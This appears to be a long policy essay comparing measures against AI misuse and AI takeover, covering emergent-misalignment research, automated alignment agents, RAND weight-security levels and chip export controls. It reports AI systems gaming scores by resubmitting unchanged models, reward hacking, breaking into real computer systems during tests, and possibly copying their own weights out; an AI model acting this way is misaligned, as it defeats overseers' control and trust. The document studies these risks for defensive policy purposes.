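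In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the result at OpenAI and also produced it by training models on bad advice in areas including health, law and car maintenance. They asked each model 44 questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Reinforcement learning that merely rewarded wrong answers had the same effect, while training on correct answers in the same areas did not. After the insecure-code training, further training on about 200 harmless examples was enough to suppress the misalignment.

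Later experiments found fairly high rates in other models:

- *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misaligned answers 26.8% of the time after medical training, 34.5% after financial training and 27.3% after sports training, from 1,344 answers in each case.
- In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), the rate for a small open model, OLMo 3 7B, was above 40% after training on wrong advice. Before that, more than 95% of its answers were aligned.
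- *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) gives a rise from zero to 40.7% for Llama 3.3 70B after training on risky financial advice. Editing the model's internal representations towards honesty brought the rate down to between 20.8% and 24.2%, so the technique repaired about half the damage.

These percentages aren't comparable, because the researchers used different questions and graders. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tried to fix this by putting eight open models through the same procedure with 13 harmful training sets. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour on 3,202 test items, leaving out items on the subject of the training. For each behaviour they calculated:

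(rate after training − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

A model that went from bad answers half the time to bad answers three-quarters of the time would score 0.5. Average scores ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, with no clear relation to model size. Both extremes need some caution because the training method may have reached too little of the Qwen model to change it, and Ministral also lost some general ability, which can look like misalignment. Training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers on average across the eight models on the short test that most earlier studies used, but the longer test detected a rise in discrimination.

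Researchers disagree about the explanation. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of activity in GPT-4o, which they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the ordinary model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the badly trained models. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, think the effect is ordinary generalisation from the training data. They used the original model's internal activity to measure how far each test question was from the harmful training examples. After training, the model tended to give more malicious answers to closer questions, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice. They averaged scores over groups of up to 20 questions, which tends to make a correlation look stronger. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that a model's internal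 activity before the harmful training could help predict its answers afterwards.

Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code and code as advice without changing the content, which cut misalignment by 52.5% on average. A correction from a model trained on insecure code made a model trained on bad medical advice worse. If they are right, developers can't count on one general fix for misalignment, even when bad training data caused all of it.

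A developer could also cause misalignment by accident. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), misalignment rose when models learned to reward hack, which means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in how training measures success. When the training prompts presented reward hacking as acceptable, misalignment stayed close to the level of models that never learned to do it. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a misaligned model produced lists of numbers, and training another model on those lists could make it misaligned too, even after the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations.

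### How far the two problems share a cause

Most of the evidence is against the view that emergent misalignment is just a breakdown of refusals. If that view were right, stronger refusals would help prevent both misuse and takeover.

Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests. It gave misaligned answers only 7% of the time, in a few narrow areas, so a model that will help anyone isn't necessarily malicious. When they trained it on bad advice, it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version did after the same training. Refusal training made little difference in that experiment, but it seemed to give some protection when they trained another model with reinforcement learning.

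Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, studied open models with up to 32 billion parameters. They found a set of parameters, at most about one in 100,000, that the models needed to comply with harmful requests. Disabling the set identified from one type of harm also reduced harmful responses of other, unrelated types. It did not protect a model from emergent misalignment during later training, but disabling a different small set did, often across several kinds of bad advice. Harmful compliance and emergent misalignment therefore each seem to have a mechanism shared across their different forms, but the two mechanisms look different.

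Domingues and colleagues found a similar split in behaviour. Models' willingness to help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons rose least, by at most 0.176 on their scale for any model. Deception rose in every model, though by only 0.005 in Qwen3.8-27B. A test for emergent misalignment would therefore be a poor guide to whether a model will help with a biological weapon, and developers need other safeguards against such help, such as filters for biological content.

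A little harmful training can weaken a model's refusals and can also make the model malicious, so checking training data and limiting who can retrain a powerful model should help prevent both misuse and takeover. Refusal training is less certain to help with both, and a funder worried about takeover shouldn't assume that paying for better refusals will do much to prevent it. A thief who retrains a stolen model to help with an attack might also end up with a model that deceives the thief.

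All of this evidence comes from chatbots' answers to questions, usually graded by another model. Li and colleagues compared 200 of their model-assigned grades with a human's and found a correlation of about 0.6, which is respectable but leaves a lot of disagreement. Recommending a bank robbery also takes far less capability than planning and carrying out a takeover.

### Automated alignment research

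Alignment research may soon become much cheaper. Chen and colleagues assigned AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to fix ten known failures in other models. One was compliance with jailbreaks, which is a misuse problem. Others were deception, power seeking and reward hacking, which matter more for AI takeover.

Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, propose a training method, train a small model for about half an hour on one chip, and send it to a separate evaluator for a score. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times as large.

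For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favors the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. The researchers earned $150 an hour, while an agent costs about $4 an hour in model fees. Running five agents for 48 hours therefore cost $960, plus the chips.

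Fixing one failure can make another worse, so Chen and colleagues also had agents try to fix all ten together. The agents succeeded on two open models, with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters. In another test, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, and the researchers rejected any method that significantly worsened one of the ten failures. After 60 hours, the model scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. These results are the most direct evidence so far that the same research can reduce both misuse and misalignment.

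They don't address Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's concern that someone will use alignment techniques for a harmful purpose. If automated research made alignment cheaper, it would also be cheaper for a malicious designer or someone who steals a model.

Chen and colleagues also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model to try to get a better score by chance. None of the methods they reported came from a cheating attempt. They warn that an agent trying harder to avoid detection might do more damage.

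A bigger limitation is that the agents need a benchmark to improve against. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that much of alignment research consists of vague tasks that people find hard to check. Even if no agent sabotages the work, the results could look convincing but contain serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice, and developers could then be confident in a system that isn't safe. Automation may therefore bring faster progress on jailbreaks, where failures are usually visible, than on models that behave well until they have a real chance of taking over. A funder worried about takeover would do better to pay people to work on failures that nobody has a good test for yet.

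## What securing model weights prevents

Refusals, filters and monitoring depend on the developer running the model. A thief who copies the weights can run the model on other machines without filters or monitoring, and can train away its refusals. The developer can't switch the copy off or take it back. Weight security therefore matters for preventing both mass casualties and extinction, since many other safeguards fail without it.

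*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, explains that someone who stole a model's weights would need little else to use it. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and training Google's Gemini Ultra cost nearly $200 million, but running such a model cost less than half a cent per 750 words or so. The thief would also have to know the model's architecture, but might be able to work it out from the weights. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

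### RAND's five levels

After interviewing 32 experts, including security staff from AI companies and government, RAND defined five security levels by the attackers that each should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers, and experienced ones who attack at random |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Individual professional hackers, and capable groups for which the target is a low priority |
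| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal hackers, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | Intelligence agencies, and the kind of operation that top states can run more than 100 times a year |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The handful of operations that matter most to the most powerful states |

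A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" stop the attackers listed for that level. For SL5, RAND says only that someone could plausibly claim the system would stop most of them. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. SL3 has two independent layers of defence, SL4 has four and SL5 has eight. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to do so.

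These levels are still the common vocabulary in late 2026, and several groups are turning them into standards. In March, the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with security engineers from the leading AI companies, issued a first draft for the top level, SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The goal is for companies to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to. The draft concentrates on what takes longest to prepare, such as buildings and chips.

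RAND has become more optimistic about part of the problem. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes SL5 sites that "can be built today with proven technologies". But these sites would only run models that are already trained. AI companies also have to train new models and experiment on them, which is harder on machines cut off from the outside world.

The US government is working on standards too. NIST, the US standards agency, released a draft of *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026) in July. The White House's AI Action Plan had called for standards for high-security data centres, and the draft is a response to that, according to a law firm's summary, *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). The agenda for a NIST workshop that month (NIST, 2026) lists talks on the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for SL3 and a government framework for data centres.

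### Theft by criminals or terrorists

Security level 3 (SL3) is the lowest level meant to keep out well-resourced terrorists. It is also the lowest that addresses theft by employees, so a single disgruntled employee could steal the model from a company at SL2.

Whether SL3 is enough depends on what the model can do. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic recommends precautions against opportunistic theft if a model could help people with a basic technical education make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. It recommends security roughly in line with SL4 if a model could help a well-funded team design a new weapon with effects like those of COVID-19 or worse. A team that can hire recent PhDs from leading universities may also be able to hire good hackers.

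### Theft by a state

A government might steal a model to use in its own attacks or to catch up in AI development. SL4 should stop most of a government's routine operations, but only SL5 is meant to stop an operation that the government treats as a top priority.

As described earlier, Stein-Perlman worried that a developer has no time to be careful if rivals can steal its best research model. Thiergart and colleagues have much the same situation in mind, since they see the main use of SL5 as protecting a company that is close to fully automating AI research.

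At the same point, Anthropic recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", although it also wants protection against groups backed by top-tier states. The SL4 recommendation is hard to reconcile with RAND's definitions. A government that expected a stolen model to transform its own AI research would presumably make the theft a top priority, which calls for SL5. Anthropic adds that the requirement should depend on the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible safety regime, so it could rise if a hostile state did not join.

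Even perfect weight security would protect only part of a company's lead. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the methods and know-how that make models better, which are spread across code, documents and people's memories. Someone can pass on some of them in a short conversation. RAND proposes a separate set of five security levels for them. A state that learned the methods and had enough chips could train a comparable model without stealing one. A terrorist group couldn't, so weight security is a more complete defence against terrorists than against a rival state.

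### A model copying itself out

RAND defined its security levels by human attackers, so no level corresponds to a model that tries to copy its own weights to machines outside its developer's control. Thiergart and colleagues treat such a model as a kind of insider. They say the defences against it overlap substantially with those against states, but their draft has no measures specific to misaligned AI. Defending against such a model therefore requires at least the insider controls that begin at SL3. If the model is as capable as a state's best hackers, it requires SL5 and probably further measures.

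One SL5 measure illustrates the overlap because it works the same way whether a spy, an employee or the model is sending data out. Under the draft, the weights stay inside "weight enclaves", groups of machines whose connections to the rest of the network physically limit how fast data can leave. Frontier models take up terabytes. If a model occupied one terabyte and the limit were 100 kilobytes a second (an invented figure), copying it out would take almost four months, even if nothing else used the connection. The same connection could carry about 17,000 words of plain text a second.

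RAND's experts argued about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive.

Stopping a model from copying itself also doesn't stop it from doing harm where it already runs. A misaligned model could sabotage safety research or train its successor badly without moving its weights. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which the company's models broke into real computer systems during tests, after a mistake in an outside evaluator's setup gave them internet access. Neither these models nor the OpenAI models that breached Hugging Face needed to copy themselves to do this.

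Limits on copying model weights won't stop every attempt, so monitoring has to catch the rest. A 2024 post, *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, complained that Anthropic's original policy had covered "containment", which included preventing models from copying themselves out, while the new version covered only security. Anthropic's current plans again treat the model as a possible threat. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), the company says it aims by January 2027 to keep central records of all its critical AI development work and to use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by insiders, "both human and AI".

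### Whether the two aims call for different levels

Splitting weight security's entry in the earlier invented example shows how the aims could agree that the work is important and disagree about how much of it to buy. Suppose that reaching SL3 provides most of the protection against misuse, and that going on to SL5 provides most of the protection against takeover (the figures are again in percentage points):

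| Step | Cut in misuse catastrophe | Cut in takeover | Threshold score | Extinction score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to SL3 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.026 |
| From SL3 to SL5 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.125 |

The step to SL5 contributes 39% of the threshold score and 83% of the extinction score. It is also much more expensive than the step to SL3, so a funder who wants to prevent mass casualties might reasonably stop at SL3 and spend the remaining money on biosecurity. Reaching only SL3 would achieve little for a funder whose aim is to prevent extinction.

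The division is less clear in practice, partly because terrorists could get weights that someone else stole. Stein-Perlman points out that a state or other sophisticated attacker could steal the weights and then sell them, publish them or store them insecurely. He recommended only SL3 for 2025 models, but thought that real assurance of safety would require SL5.

Nevo warns in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI models will increasingly strengthen adversaries with few resources. If AI gives a criminal group the skills of an intelligence agency, a company will need SL4 measures to keep out people whom SL3 measures used to stop. Anthropic also recommends roughly SL4 for models that could help create new pathogens. People who care only about mass casualties may therefore want SL4 within a few years, and the two aims would then differ only over the step from SL4 to SL5.

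The experts RAND consulted disagreed about how much that last step achieves. They mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2, but some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. If the first group is right, SL3 is enough for both aims. If the second is right, no amount of spending on security will keep a determined state out, and someone worried about a race would do better to fund work on agreements between states.

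Securing model weights doesn't help if the developer has already published them. It also does less to stop terrorists once they can download a model nearly as capable as the one a company is guarding.

### What companies claim, and what outsiders can check

Of the 2026 plans discussed here, Anthropic's are the most detailed. Its roadmap sets the goal of being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Anthropic hopes and expects that its current measures will keep meeting this goal, but says it can't promise a particular level of effectiveness against future attackers. It doesn't claim in this statement to meet any of RAND's levels.

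Anthropic aims to achieve "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 2027. It also thinks its models could plausibly automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. If both dates are right, the models that states would most want to steal may exist before the improvements are finished, and a year or more before the SL5 Task Force's target.

Anthropic has also tried out some of what SL5 would involve. Its *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of completed and changed plans, records that in May the company doubted that isolated networks were feasible within the next year or two, "when powerful AI may be developed". It postponed the project to put more effort into ordinary hardening. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would slow its work, but had not focused on matching physical security. It now plans to run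 some models in isolated environments soon.

A second project checks that outputs come from a particular set of weights. This would help reveal whether an attacker had secretly altered a model after training, for example to make it serve someone else. So far, the project has found one harmless glitch.

Anthropic recommends stricter security for the industry than it commits to itself. For models that can automate AI research, it recommends that the industry meet roughly SL4, but its own plan is to complete ambitious security research projects. It says it can't commit to the industry recommendations unilaterally. According to Stein-Perlman, its policy in 2025 still promised protection against state-level theft by the time AI dramatically sped up AI progress.

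His review also records what other companies claimed in August 2025, which may since have changed. Google DeepMind said it had reached SL2. He believed this but thought SL2 was inadequate, and the company planned to go no further than SL4. OpenAI said it had "sufficiently minimized" the risk but didn't say which attackers it could stop, and he guessed that it was slightly above SL2. xAI had published no plan for future security.

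Outsiders can do little to check such claims. In a May 2025 talk, *Security*, a co-leader of the SL5 Task Force had to give a personal estimate of how secure AI companies were because that information wasn't public. Anthropic shares its full roadmap with its full-time employees, its board and the trust that helps oversee the company, but removes some details from the public version, partly to avoid helping attackers. That is a fair reason for secrecy, but it means readers can check only whether Anthropic says it met a goal, not how secure the company is.

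An independent auditor with access to the full plans could do better. Anthropic promises at least one outside review of its risk reports once its models reach the automated-research threshold. An auditor would also need a standard to audit against, and RAND says its 2024 lists of measures are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. The SL3 standard and the NIST work could provide one. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a set of policy proposals, would define a "critical safety incident" to include the unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights and malicious changes to them.

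### Misuse by people with authorised access

Weight security does not prevent misuse by the people who are supposed to control the model. A company's leaders could use the model to seize power, or a government could order the company to hand it over. Strong security might strengthen their position, because nobody else would have a comparable model to resist them with.

This limit matters most to the aim of preventing extinction, which here includes preventing permanent subjugation by a small group. It is also awkward for supporters of SL5, who generally expect to need the government's help. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that only a government can provide secure sites with classified protections and the counterintelligence support that SL5 requires, and that market forces won't lead companies to pay for that level of security. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private companies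 can vet their own staff well enough. A government that ran the sites and vetted the staff would be well placed to take control of the models.

Controls on insiders can help somewhat. The SL5 draft requires two people to authorise critical operations on protected models, which would hinder one rogue executive but not a group of leaders acting together. For companies whose models can automate AI research, Anthropic recommends rules and monitoring that bind everyone "up to and including the company's CEO". Someone independent of the CEO would have to enforce these controls.

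Ordinary users don't need the weights either, since they can try to get dangerous help through the company's own service. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in spring 2026 a few contractors at data-labelling firms used a flaw to access Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks they could reach Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models, without the filters that block biological content. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and cut off the access within 90 minutes. Nobody took any weights, so even SL5 protection of the weights might not have prevented this failure.

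### The cost to research

Strict security slows the people who work on a model. RAND says that SL4 requires significantly bigger sacrifices of productivity and convenience than the levels below it. At SL5, a company would leave a serious fault in a running system unfixed for longer rather than connect an outside device to the isolated network.

These restrictions would also slow some safety research. Interpretability research, which studies a model's internal workings, needs direct access to the weights, so the SL5 draft would allow it only inside the weight enclaves. No code may run there until someone has tested and signed it, so researchers who write new code for every experiment would have to wait each time. The delays would matter most for work on preventing extinction, which relies on alignment research and is also the strongest reason for adopting SL5.

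Limiting access to weights can also hinder outside evaluators. Some of RAND's experts said that weights can't be secure unless at most a few dozen people have access, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical. RAND suggests letting most people use the weights through restricted software that prevents copying. This would work for many tests of what a model does, but less well for research that has to alter the model's internals, unless the developer designed the software to support that research.

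People who want AI development to slow down may not mind a measure that slows every company, but it becomes a problem if only the careful companies adopt it. Stein-Perlman thinks that even a company focused on safety shouldn't adopt SL5 alone, partly because less careful rivals would overtake it. If SL5 is too burdensome, he thinks the company should keep its security substantially better than its rivals', prepare to prove it, say publicly that the race is making everyone insecure, and try to agree with the others on raising standards together.

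## What control over computing power prevents

A state that can't steal a frontier model may still be able to train one if it has enough chips. Compute governance is meant to keep chips from such a state, or at least let others see how it uses them. In principle, the same controls could stop a terrorist group from training a model to help design a pathogen, or a careless company from building a system that nobody can control. These controls are practical because, as Scher and colleagues point out, frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips.

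### Export controls and customer checks

Under an export control, a company needs a government licence to sell certain products abroad. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but it relaxed the rules in January 2026. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials began to judge some sales to China case by case instead of presuming they would refuse them. Its conditions capped shipments of each product to China and Macau at half the amount shipped for use in the United States.

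Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries. The Institute for Progress estimates that this could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

Under a rule that the Commerce Department issued on 16 November, a company that sells advanced chips to a foreign data centre must find out who the centre's customers are and who owns those customers, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The seller needs a licence if the centre, alone or linked with others, will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies from China and other restricted countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates that to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If the data centre won't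 identify its customers, the government presumes that the seller knows it needs a licence. Most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, because officials see a high risk of smuggling there.

These checks are better suited to competition between states than to stopping terrorists. They depend on where a customer's parent company has its headquarters, not on what the customer intends to do, and a group that rented a few dozen chips would stay far below the limit.

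Congress may soon add to the controls. By early December, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, senior lawmakers had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed:

- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months.
- The Match Act would push allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to restrict sales of the machines that make chips.
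- The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to come with some way of detecting smuggling.

A month earlier, The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the administration had discussed the bills with lawmakers but not endorsed them. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes a fourth bill, the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the Commerce Department authority over rented computing power.

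### Reporting duties

Some laws require developers to tell the government about very large training runs. Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks once the training of a general-purpose model passes 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations to the US government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's SB 53 applies to frontier developers, which it defines using a threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

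Officials can use a reporting requirement to learn which companies to question and when, but it doesn't stop anyone from training a model. How much it helps prevent mass casualties or extinction therefore depends on what officials can do with the answers. Unless they can check the chips, they also have to trust the developer's own count of the computing power it used.

### Checking where chips are

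Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the leading method of checking where a chip is. A "landmark server" at a known location signals the chip and times how long it takes to reply with proof of its identity. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a chip answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 5 milliseconds, the signal covered at most 1,500 kilometres there and back, and the chip is within 750 kilometres of the server. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away, would need at least 17 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't make it arrive sooner. The check relies on the chip's identity being hard to copy, because otherwise another machine in Malaysia could answer for it.

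*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, concludes that such a system is feasible at a "non-trivial cost". The system would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive. But CSET finds significant shortcomings that it thinks have had too little attention, and it wants physical inspections to follow up the leads.

TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia, without waiting for the law, will make foreign "neoclouds", firms that specialise in renting out AI chips, install its location software. The software so far covers more than 100,000 of the millions of chips Nvidia has sold. The company hasn't said what happens to a customer who refuses.

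The Chip Security Act may be less strict than it sounds. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, examines the version that a House committee passed in March. It gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose a requirement, which "periodic" audits would satisfy. Rehman argues that inspectors have to arrive at random or at very short notice, because otherwise a smuggler can move the evidence first.

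### Verifying a limit or a pause

Knowing where a chip is doesn't reveal what it is computing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a 2025 report, therefore lists three goals: locating chips, confirming that known chips aren't being used for a large training run, and confirming that the results of a model's safety tests are authentic.

The MIRI team's July project is about limiting the connections between chips, which is one way to rule out a large training run. Chips have to exchange huge amounts of data to train a model together, but much less to run a finished one. Slow connections could therefore prevent a company from training a new model while still letting it serve customers with its existing one.

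*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a "pause button" built from caps on training, a register of chips, and offline licensing, in which a chip stops working unless it gets a fresh licence. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and have inspectors monitor every run between 10²² and 10²⁴.

Nobody could enforce such an agreement reliably today. The April 2026 review *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the international proposals depend on tools that "do not yet exist at governance grade", including meters on the chips and cryptographic proof that a training run obeyed the rules. The export controls in force are much cruder, but they need only paperwork, customs officers and some knowledge of who owns a data centre.

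### How long a limit lasts

Every limit on computing power weakens as developers find ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Suppose that a dangerous capability needs 10²⁶ operations today and that efficiency improves by a factor of g each year. After t years:

operations needed = 10²⁶ ÷ gᵗ

If efficiency triples every year, a capability that initially needs 10²⁶ operations will need about 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two years. If efficiency improves sixfold every year, it will need about 2.8 × 10²⁴. A model with that capability would then fall well below the 10²⁶ reporting threshold, and in the faster case also below Europe's threshold of 10²⁵.

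The same formula gives the time until a smaller group can train the model. The figures in the table are for a group that trains for a year and runs its chips at 40% of full speed, which is realistic for a large training run.

| H100 chips the group has | Operations in a year | Wait if efficiency triples yearly | Wait if it improves sixfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | About 10²⁵ | 2.1 years | 1.3 years |
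| 75 | About 10²⁴ | 4.2 years | 2.6 years |
| 8 | About 10²³ | 6.3 years | 3.9 years |

The top row is roughly the limit in the November rule. The bottom row is a single server, worth about $250,000 at 2025 prices. Each tenfold cut in a group's chips delays it by the same amount, between 1.3 and 2.1 years. During the 18 months that the AI Overwatch Act would guarantee, the computing power needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of 5 to 15.

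These waits may be underestimates for an amateur group, which would also need data, skilled staff and methods that companies may keep secret. A group that downloads a released model instead of training one may have a shorter wait, because running a finished model takes so little computing power that none of these controls would stop it.

Controls on chips postpone the danger of mass casualties, and the delay is still valuable. Suppose that once a dangerous capability is widespread, there is a 1% chance each year of an attack that kills 10 million people. A two-year delay would then prevent 200,000 expected deaths, even if nobody used the time to prepare. The delay would be worth far more if governments spent those years on DNA screening and vaccines, so a funder who pays for chip controls to prevent mass casualties should want to fund biosecurity too.

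### Whether takeover depends on the largest systems

An AI system able to overpower humanity would have to be more capable than any that exists now. If more training makes systems more capable, one of the few largest computing clusters will probably produce it. Governments can find those clusters easily because each uses as much electricity as a city.

Suppose that such a system would need 10²⁸ operations with today's methods, an invented figure because nobody knows the real one. A limit of 10²⁴ would hold for 8.4 years if efficiency tripled each year and for 5.1 years if it improved sixfold. Both periods are twice as long as for the capability that needs 10²⁶. The limit still fails eventually, which is why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research on AI algorithms as well as chips. If that cut the yearly improvement to a factor of 1.5, the limit would last about 23 years. But a ban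 on research is much harder to enforce than a limit on clusters.

Another reason to think the largest systems matter most for takeover is that a system's ability to seize power depends on what opposes it. A model that could overwhelm the defences of 2027 might fail against those of 2035, when defenders would be running much stronger models, provided those models did what the defenders wanted. A pathogen, by contrast, can kill people even if defenders have more computing power. But this argument fails under a halt, because the defenders' models would stop improving while small, illegal projects caught up.

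Smaller systems could become dangerous sooner than the example suggests. If a takeover needed only 10²⁶ operations, the table above would apply to it too. Once trained, a misaligned model needs chips only to run, and those chips might not have to be its developer's. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned in September that misaligned agents could within 6 to 12 months create lasting botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Limits on large clusters might prevent the training of such an agent but would not stop one already running on hijacked computers.

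OpenAI, whose models breached Hugging Face, is a frontier company, which fits the idea that the largest systems become dangerous first. This is weak evidence, because frontier companies also run the most tests and get the most scrutiny. A funder worried about takeover has good reason to favour control of the largest clusters, but should expect it to help for years rather than decades.

### The racing conflict

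The two aims conflict most over how fast to develop AI. Someone who mainly fears what a rival, whether China or another company, would do with powerful AI has a reason to build it first. Someone who mainly fears AI takeover thinks that whoever builds it first may lose control of it, and that racing leaves less time to prevent this.

Both can support keeping chips from China. A country with a two-year lead can slow down for nearly two years without being overtaken, so the controls could give researchers more time to work on alignment, unless the leader uses its lead to get further ahead.

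The disagreement is therefore mostly about clusters in the United States. The November chip rule and the bills attached to the defence bill restrict foreign buyers, and none of them limits how large a model an American company may train domestically. This makes sense for someone who fears a hostile state, but it does not limit the growth of the largest clusters, where a takeover might be most likely to start.

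Racing to get ahead of China is also a poor defence against terrorists. It doesn't keep dangerous capabilities from small groups, and if competition speeds up efficiency gains, those groups will get them sooner. The argument for racing rests on fear of misuse by other states and companies, and preventing that misuse is only part of the mass-casualty aim. The argument can also come from the extinction aim, if the worry is that a rival would use AI to impose a permanent dictatorship.

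### The calls to slow down in 2026

The employees who signed July's letter wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", Fortune reported. They asked for help developing those tools but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who strongly endorsed the request in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stressed that it was about preparing for later coordination. An earlier open letter from the Future of Life Institute went much further, calling for a moratorium on superintelligence. More than 50,000 people signed it, according to the AI Safety Newsletter.

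Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that AI companies' leaders increasingly thought a slowdown might be necessary, but that no company could risk slowing down alone. A company that fears takeover may therefore keep racing even though it would prefer that everyone slow down.

Amodei (2026) then wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He wanted a slowdown because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown what agents might do outside their assigned task. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for alignment.

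He proposed three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company, with the access of an employee, to check whether it followed its own safety practices. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, which he said would partly need government support for legal reasons. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The evaluators could make the other steps easier, since a company that can see its rivals slowing down has less reason to race.

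Amodei wanted to slow AI development while staying ahead of China, so he backed restrictions on China's access to chips and chipmaking machines. These restrictions address the fear that China would overtake during a slowdown, but they make an agreement with China harder to reach. Alberto Romero, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* calling the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development.

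Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all supported Amodei, according to Romero, and Altman promised to admit independent evaluators too. Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins." Some critics distrusted the source. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition makes the dangers worse but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He thought the industry shouldn't be left to regulate itself.

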